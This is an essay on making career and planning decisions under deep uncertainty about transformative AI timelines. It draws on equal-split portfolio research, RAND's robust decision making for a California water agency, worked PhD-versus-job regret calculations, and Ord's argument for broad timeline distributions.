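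If the study changed any decision, it was probably by making the threshold look sharp. A government with debt at 85% of national income would have accepted much larger cuts to avoid losing 2.9 points of growth a year than to avoid losing 1. A vaguer belief that high debt is somewhat risky would have been closer to the corrected figures. Of the two examples, this one better supports the view that a bad model can be worse than none, but it still relies on a guess about what governments would have done without the study.

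### The beliefs behind a simple rule

An investor who splits their money equally makes no estimates, but the split isn't always the best choice. According to DeMiguel and colleagues' draft, Markowitz's calculation would recommend an equal split if each asset's expected return above the risk-free rate were proportional to the risk it adds to the equal portfolio. For example, if two assets have volatilities of 10% and 20% and a correlation of 0.5, an equal split is best only if the second asset's expected return above the risk-free rate is 2.5 times the first's. If it is only twice as high, the investor should hold less of the second.

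Yuan and Zhou identify another case. If a single factor, such as the overall stock market, explains all the assets' expected returns and their other risks average out, the equal split approaches the best possible Sharpe ratio as the number of assets grows. They doubt this holds perfectly for the S&P 500, but an equal split among randomly chosen shares from the index did almost as well as the index.

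An equal split can also make sense for someone who distrusts all the available probabilities. *The 1/N investment strategy is optimal under high model ambiguity* (Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal, 2012) shows that splitting money equally is rational for an investor who wants to limit risk and is uncertain enough about how losses are distributed. *Even allocation strategy under high model ambiguity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends this to donations. If the uncertainty is high and similar for every option, an equal split roughly maximises the worst-case expected value. The post adds that doing nothing is one of the options and gets only an equal share if it is equally uncertain, so knowing nothing about the options doesn't justify inaction.

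The result of an equal split also depends on which options are listed. An investor who divides money equally among three share funds and one bond fund puts 75% into shares, but if the provider adds two more bond funds, the figure drops to 50%. Someone who claims to have no idea when transformative AI will arrive has the same problem. If they give equal weight to 2030, 2035 and 2045, they assign a two-thirds chance to arrival by 2035, but that chance falls to one third if they choose 2030, 2045 and 2060 instead.

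Ignoring AI altogether also amounts to a particular forecast. In the formula for PhDs, it means treating the median wait as infinite, so any increase in later output justifies the degree.

### Choosing a career is different from choosing a portfolio

Researchers can test the equal split on decades of monthly returns, which is how they know it performs well. Transformative AI will arrive at most once, so nobody can test a timeline distribution this way. This is a reason to trust AI forecasts less than estimated returns, but it also means there is no record of people choosing better careers by ignoring AI timelines. Forecasters can at least test some inputs, such as how quickly algorithms improve, before transformative AI arrives.

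One person also can't divide their career equally among 25 jobs, and the equal split succeeds partly by spreading risk across many assets. Someone who ignores the forecasts and takes the most conventional job doesn't spread their risk, and has no reason to expect that job to be nearly as good as their best option.

A choice between two careers doesn't magnify errors as the portfolio calculation does. In the break-even test, if $p$ is the right probability of early arrival and $p_*$ is the break-even point, the expected advantage of a slow project worth $L$ over a quick one worth $S$ is

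$$(1-p)L - S = L(p_* - p).$$

Someone chooses wrongly only if their estimate and the right probability are on opposite sides of $p_*$. Their loss is then at most $L$ times the error in their estimate. Suppose the slow project is worth 1.5 times the quick one, so that the break-even point is 33%. A person who believes 30% when the right figure is 36% loses 4% of the value of a quick project. If they believe 20% and the right figure is 60%, they lose 40%. Large errors can still cause large losses, but a small error can't lead to anything like a 635% bet.

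The comparison with portfolios is closer when someone scores many options and picks the highest. Suppose they compare ten familiar jobs, whose value they can estimate to within about 10%, with a speculative plan whose estimate is typically off by the full value of a job. If the errors are normally distributed, the plan will get the highest score more than a third of the time, even if it is worth a fifth less than each job. A plan designed for very early AI is often the most speculative option, so a high score may only mean that the person overestimated it.

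People can correct for unreliable estimates. DeMiguel and colleagues' simplest model gave every estimate full weight, but a student who reads that there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 can ask who produced the figure, compare it with other forecasts and give it little weight. The student can also limit the harm from a bad forecast by taking a leave of absence instead of withdrawing from university, much as a ban on short sales limits the harm from bad estimates for an investor.

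## Planning without an agreed distribution: water supply and a PhD choice

titotal ended his critique of AI 2027 by advising people to look for plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty about AI. That leaves open how to find one. Water managers face a similar problem, because they build for decades of weather that nobody can predict reliably, and some of them have tried a method called robust decision making. RAND, an American research organisation, developed it. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, warns that searching for predictions can do harm on problems like climate change, and presents the method as a way to make better decisions without better predictions.

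The method has roughly five steps:

1. List the plans under consideration.
2. Simulate how each plan performs in many different futures.
3. Find the conditions in which each plan fails.
4. Add steps that would help in those conditions, and decide what sign should trigger them.
5. Ask how likely the failures would have to be to justify paying for protection.

People who plan this way consider probabilities last instead of starting from a timeline distribution, and by then the question may have become much easier to answer.

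### Testing a water plan in 200 futures

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water to an area east of Los Angeles. In the mid-2000s it served 800,000 people and expected up to 300,000 more by 2025. Just over half of its water came from the local groundwater basin, about a third from imports and 1% from recycling. Its 2005 plan was to increase groundwater use by 75% and recycle more than six times as much wastewater. The agency was confident that the plan would work if the climate stayed the same, but it hadn't checked what would happen otherwise.

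RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) describes the test. The researchers built a simulation of the region's water supply and demand up to 2040. They varied the weather, the behaviour of the groundwater basin, the type of new housing, the cost of imports and how quickly the agency met its targets. They based the weather on projections from 21 climate models, in which winter precipitation could rise by about 10% by 2030 but was more likely to fall, by up to 20%.

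The researchers then ran the 2005 plan, unchanged, through 200 futures in which precipitation declined. They counted the plan as failing when the total cost over 35 years exceeded $3.75 billion, about 20% more than the agency would pay if all its assumptions held. The plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200 futures. In one of these, supplying water cost $3.4 billion and shortages added $1.9 billion.

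A statistical search for what the failures had in common found that the plan was likely to become very expensive only if precipitation fell a lot, climate change cut imports sharply, and less water seeped into the groundwater basin. These three conditions explain 70% of the failures (Lempert 2008, *Long-Term Water Management Under Climate Uncertainty*). The agency could therefore worry less about the other uncertain inputs, such as whether it would meet its recycling target.

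RAND compared nine plans. One was the original, four added extra measures at the start and then stayed fixed, and four allowed for later changes. Under the flexible plans, the agency would track the five-year average of its supply reserves. If the average fell below a set level, the agency would capture more storm water and do more to help customers use less water. Adding only this rule to the original plan reduced the failures from about 120 to 30, fewer than under two of the four fixed plans. Taking every extra measure at the start eliminated almost all the failures.

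The 120 failures don't mean the plan had a 60% chance of failing. RAND left out every future with more precipitation and chose the rest to cover the range of possibilities, not to match how likely each one was.

To illustrate the last step, suppose a package of extra measures costs $100 million and would halve the $1.9 billion shortage cost in the dry future described above. It would save $950 million in that future and nothing in the others, so it is worth buying if the chance of that future is above about 11%. Managers who disagree about whether the chance is 20% or 50% can still agree to buy it. The real agency had an easier choice because it expected local supplies to become cheaper than imports, so acting early would save money as well as reduce the risk. The main drawbacks were the staff time and political goodwill required, whereas people choosing a career rarely have an option that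 good.

### What the managers made of it

RAND presented its results to the agency's managers, local politicians and residents in four workshops. Groves, Knopman and colleagues documented the workshops in *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers* (2008) so that RAND could refine the approach. The first three workshops compared robust decision making with ordinary scenarios and with a probabilistic forecast.

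The forecast was that the 2005 plan would leave only a 7% chance of a shortage if the agency met its targets. *Embracing Uncertainty* (Raucher, Raucher and Kaatz, 2015) reports that the group rejected this approach very early because they didn't believe the probabilities behind it. The scenarios were easier to follow. In a hotter, drier future, there would be shortages in 19% of years if the agency met its targets and in 42% if it missed them. In Lempert's survey, participants strongly agreed that the results of robust decision making were usable in planning, but strongly disagreed that the results were easy to explain to decision-makers.

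After the last workshop, 40% of participants thought bad outcomes from climate change were more likely than they had before. The method doesn't estimate likelihood, but some participants may have mistaken the number of failures for a probability.

It is unclear how much the analysis changed the agency's decisions. Lempert says it helped the agency decide to invest more in efficiency in the near term and adapt later if necessary. Raucher and colleagues write that the agency expanded and accelerated its spending on recycled water and desalination because of the results, but also that the extra analysis did not affect the final decision. Their source, the agency's former general manager, couldn't tell whether support for the plan had grown because of the results or because RAND had led the discussions well. The agency later went back to ordinary scenarios, which were cheaper and easier to use.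 It had also been disappointed when RAND widened the test to more than 2,000 combinations of assumptions, because no short list of threats emerged and the agency had no clear signs to watch for.

The best evidence for the method comes from a simulation, in which a rule that cost little to adopt reduced failures from 120 to 30. Nobody has shown that the agency ended up with a better water supply than a simpler analysis would have produced.

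Another case in the same collection shows what a planner can miss by using only a median. United Utilities, a British water company, would need no new supplies before 2040 under its median climate projection, but would need them by 2020 at the 75th percentile. The company decided to plan with a range, which didn't require it to settle how likely each part was.

### The same steps for a PhD

Suppose someone is choosing between a research job and a six-year PhD, and transformative AI will arrive in either 4 or 30 years. The job yields 1 unit of useful work a year. The PhD yields 0.5 a year while it lasts and 1.5 a year afterwards, and work done after AI arrives is worth nothing. These numbers are invented. If AI takes 30 years, the PhD yields $6 \times 0.5 + 24 \times 1.5 = 39$ units.

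| Plan | AI in 4 years | AI in 30 years | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work now | 4 | 30 | 9 |
| PhD | 2 | 39 | 2 |

Working now falls 9 units short of the better plan if AI comes late, and the PhD falls 2 units short if AI comes early. A person who wants to minimize their largest regret should do the PhD.

If $p$ is the chance of the early date, working now has the higher expected value only when

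$$2p > 9(1-p), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{9}{11} \approx 82\%.$$

A person who can't decide whether $p$ is 20% or 60% doesn't need to, since the PhD is better in both cases.

The result depends on what a year of work is worth in each future. Suppose a year of work is worth five times as much if AI comes early, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. In the early future the job is now worth 20 and the PhD 10. The PhD's largest regret rises to 10, above the job's 9, so the job is now the better choice under the regret rule. The break-even probability falls to $9/19$, or 47%, so someone who puts the probability of early AI at 20% would now choose the PhD, while someone who puts it at 60% would choose the job.

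This is easily confused with the claim that work done in the next four years counts five times as much no matter when AI arrives. Todd's argument about a growing field is closer to that claim. Under it, the values for the late future also change, to 46 for the job and 47 for the PhD, and the job is better whenever $p$ is above $1/11$, or 9%. Someone who uses a multiplier for early work should therefore know which claim they believe.

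### Where the PhD fails, and what to add

We can follow the water study more closely by trying every arrival date instead of two. If AI arrives after $T$ years, and $T$ is more than six, the job yields $T$ and the PhD yields $3 + 1.5(T-6)$. These are equal when $T = 12$. The PhD is therefore the worse choice if AI arrives within 12 years, and the better one if it arrives later. For a PhD of $d$ years with yearly output $f$ during it and $M$ afterwards, the break-even wait is

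$$T = \frac{d\,(M-f)}{M-1}.$$

If the PhD raises later output by 25%, the break-even wait is 18 years. If it doubles later output, the wait is 9 years. A three-year PhD halves all these figures. Unlike the delay formula for PhDs, which uses a forecast to calculate the multiplier a degree needs, this formula uses the multiplier to calculate a date, so a person can apply it before looking at any forecast.

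The next step is to look for changes to each plan that would help in the scenarios where it fails. One option is to start the PhD but leave for a job if there are clear signs that transformative AI is two years away. Another is to take the job now and start the PhD in four years if transformative AI hasn't arrived.

| Plan | AI in 4 years | AI in 30 years | Largest regret | Largest regret if work counts five times as much in the early future |
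|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work throughout | 4 | 30 | 9 | 9 |
| PhD, whatever happens | 2 | 39 | 2 | 10 |
| PhD, leaving on two years' warning | 3 | 39 | 1 | 5 |
| Work for four years, then PhD | 4 | 37 | 2 | 2 |

Working throughout is now a poor plan under any forecast, because working first and doing the PhD later is just as good if AI comes early and better if it comes late. The new plans also reduce the loss from a wrong forecast. Suppose that work does count five times as much in the early future and that the right value of $p$ is 20%, but the person believes it is 60%. If they had only the original two plans, they would take the job and lose 5.2 units of expected value compared with the PhD. With the two flexible plans, they would work first and lose only 0.6.

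The weakness of these plans is that they depend on a warning sign. The water agency can measure its reserves, but the student has no comparable way to tell that transformative AI is two years away. If the student leaves for good after two years and AI then takes 30, their total is 29, which is 10 less than if they had stayed. A correct warning gains only 1, so when both dates are equally likely, leaving on a warning beats staying only if the chance of a false alarm is below 10%. A leave of absence is much safer, because a student who works for a year and then returns to finish the degree loses only half a unit if the alarm is false.

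Waiting four years is also less informative than the example suggests. With only two possible dates, a person who reaches the fifth year knows they have 26 left. In reality they would still be unsure, and by then they might have a family, a higher salary or weaker references. Still, it takes little effort to ask a university about deferred entry before accepting a place. Raucher and colleagues describe a similar precaution at United Utilities, which builds larger storm-water tanks than it may need because the extra size adds little to the cost once it is digging.

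### Whether this avoids probabilities

Lifland doubted that people could plan this way without at least a vague idea of the probabilities, and the PhD example supports him. In the version without a multiplier, the job's regret in the late future is $0.5T - 6$, which exceeds the PhD's regret of 2 only if $T$ is above 16. Someone who lists 4 and 30 years as the possible dates will choose the PhD, and someone who lists 4 and 15 will choose the job. A person deciding whether to include 30 years has to judge whether a date that late is likely enough to matter.

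RAND made judgements like this too. It took its range of temperatures and precipitation from probabilistic projections, and it didn't test the plan against a new ice age. The method doesn't need exact probabilities within the range, but someone still has to judge which values are plausible enough to include.

Cautious people can also disagree about which rule to follow. In the original example, someone who wants the best worst outcome should take the job, since its worst payoff is 4 and the PhD's is 2. Someone who follows the regret rule should choose the PhD, given the same numbers. The rules disagree because anyone can do less useful work if AI comes early, so a person who looks only at the worst outcome always plans for the early date.

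Oddly, adding an option that nobody following the regret rule would choose can also change which of the other options it favors. Suppose the person also considers a short-term project worth 12 if AI comes early and nothing if it comes late. Its largest regret is 39, so nobody following the rule would choose it. But including it raises the PhD's regret in the early future from 2 to 10, while the job's largest regret stays at 9. Under the rule, the person should now take the job, although the values of the job and the PhD haven't changed.

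Leonard Savage, the statistician who introduced the regret rule in 1951, published the best-known argument for using probabilities three years later in *The Foundations of Statistics*. He set out conditions that he thought a rational person's choices should meet. The person must be able to rank any two options, and the rankings must be consistent. If two options give the same result in some future, that result must not affect the choice between them. Savage proved that anyone who meets these conditions, and a few more technical ones, chooses as if they had assigned one probability to each future and a value to each outcome, and were maximising expected value. The regret rule breaks his conditions, because adding the frantic project reversed the ranking of the job and the PhD.

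Savage's theorem is weaker support for timeline forecasts than it may seem. It doesn't determine which probabilities a person should have. Someone can meet all of Savage's conditions while acting as if early arrival had a 1% chance or a 90% chance. The theorem also doesn't resolve Yudkowsky's objection that writing probabilities down may not improve them.

### Using a range of probabilities

Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, challenged Savage's conditions in 1961 with the example of an urn holding 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and many of them would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices. The first implies that the chance of black is below one third, while the second implies that it is above one third,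 since yellow wins in both of the second pair of bets. Ellsberg thought these choices could be reasonable, because people know the chance of red but not the chance of black.

Later theorists described such a person as having a set of probabilities instead of one. Truman Bewley suggested in 1986 that the person should abandon their current plan only for an option that is better under every probability in the set. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 judging each option by its lowest expected value across the set.

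Suppose a person's set of probabilities for the early date runs from 20% to 60%. In the original PhD example, the break-even point is 82%, so the PhD is better at every probability in the set and the choice is settled. If work counts five times as much in the early future, the break-even point is 47%, which falls inside the set. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, the person should then take the job, because its lowest expected value is 24 and the PhD's is 21.6, both at a probability of 60%. They act as though they were sure the probability was 60%, the highest in their set. Under Bewley's rule, they should keep to their existing plan, because neither option is better at every probability in the set. DiGiovanni took a similar position in the dispute over AI 2027.

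Indecision of this kind can leave people worse off when they face a series of choices. The philosopher Adam Elga gave an example in 2010. One bet loses $10 if some event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't, and a second bet does the reverse. A person whose set of probabilities for the event runs from 10% to 80% can justify refusing either bet. But refusing both is a mistake, because accepting both guarantees a $5 gain. Someone choosing a career could do the same thing by declining a PhD place this year because AI might come early, and then declining a research job next year because AI might come late. Each decision is defensible on its own, but the person ends up in a job they never thought was best.

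One answer is to compare whole sequences of choices, as the table with four plans does. This often removes the problem, but not always, because people can't foresee every offer. A set of probabilities is most useful for finding out whether a decision is already settled. When it isn't, a person can pick a probability somewhere in the middle of the set and keep using it for later choices. This is cruder, but it at least prevents them from refusing both bets.

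### Ord's broad timelines

Ord takes a position between people who plan around a forecast and people who distrust all forecasts. In *Broad Timelines* he argues that people should respond to lasting disagreement among experts with a wide distribution. Someone with a narrow one has to believe that equally informed people almost never see the matter more clearly than they do. Many of the experts have wide distributions too. In a set of published forecasts that Epoch AI collected in 2023, every forecast had at least 50 years between a 10% chance of arrival and a 90% chance.

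Ord suggests that it would be reasonable to mix the views of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, whose medians in 2023 were 4, 13 and 40 years. If we assume, as a rough approximation, that each expert's annual chance of AI arriving stays constant, an equal mixture has a median of between 11 and 12 years, an 80% interval from about 1 year to 73, and a 25% chance of arrival within four years. The equal weights are arbitrary, and the experts' disagreement doesn't show what the weights should be, so Ord's argument supports a wide distribution much better than it supports any particular one.

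He thinks policymakers often misuse uncertainty in two ways. Some pick whichever date suits them, because experts can't rule it out. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Others wait for the uncertainty to go away, but it probably won't until transformative AI is about to arrive, and by then only crude responses will be left.

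Ord wants a mix of work for early and late arrival, with more effort on early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because people are least prepared for it. He thinks governments and academics do too little work for early arrival. He suspects that people already working on AI risk may do too much of it and too little work that takes five years or more to produce benefits, but he isn't sure, because nobody has a full picture of what they are all doing.

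A simple model shows how a field might divide its people. Suppose that each doubling of the number preparing for a given date adds the same amount of value if AI arrives then. If $p$ is the chance of early arrival and $m$ is how much more that preparation is worth than preparation for late arrival, the best share of people to put on early arrival is

$$x = \frac{pm}{pm + 1 - p}.$$

With $p = 20\%$ and no multiplier, the share is also 20%. With a multiplier of 3, it is 43%. If $p$ then rises to 25%, the share becomes 50%, so a field of 100 people should move about seven of them. A small change in a forecast therefore has a small effect on the field, and usually no effect on what a particular person should choose. Even a funder dividing money this way loses little by getting the split slightly wrong.

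### What one person can do with a wide distribution

An individual can't spread across several options as a group can, but they can still use a wide distribution to compare those options. In the original PhD example, the PhD beats the job only if AI takes more than 12 years to arrive. Ord's median is also 12 years, so half of his probability is on dates at which the job would have been better. But the PhD falls behind the job by at most 3 units, when AI arrives just as the student finishes, so these early dates reduce its expected value by at most 1.5. If AI takes 30 years or more, the PhD beats the job by 9 units over a 30-year career, so a 17% chance of such a long wait is enough to make up for all the early dates. Interpolating in Ord's distribution puts that chance at about a third, so the PhD has the higher expected value.

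The same calculation with Kokotajlo's distribution gives the PhD and the job nearly equal value, even though his median is 2030. Most of the PhD's value comes from the distribution's long tail, so someone who planned around his median alone would have rejected the degree. A person who agrees with him could choose based on the supervisor or the quality of the job offer.

The PhD is the better choice only if transformative AI arrives late, which affects what to study. Ord points out that nine years ago there were no large language models, and that by 2035 there may be different leading companies, different governments and a different public mood about AI. He concludes that work for late arrival should depend less on the details of today's world. A thesis about the quirks of one 2026 model might still help the student get a job, but if its lessons become outdated quickly and it raises later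 output by 25% instead of 50%, the break-even wait rises from 12 years to 18. The student would do better to learn methods that will apply to whatever people are building in the 2040s.

People can also spread their work over time when they can't spread it over several jobs. Ord was a graduate student when he co-founded Giving What We Can in 2009. Its members pledge part of their income to charity, and 17 years later more than 10,000 people had joined. He offers it as an example of a project whose value compounds, though most new organisations don't grow like that. But he started it alongside his studies, so his whole career didn't depend on the project having 17 years to grow.

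As with research projects, an applicant's best choice depends partly on how many people are already preparing for each outcome. If the model's best split has 43 out of 100 people preparing for early arrival, and 70 are already doing so, the next person should usually prepare for late arrival, even if they expect AI to come soon. An applicant can ask funders and research groups which kinds of work they struggle to find people for.
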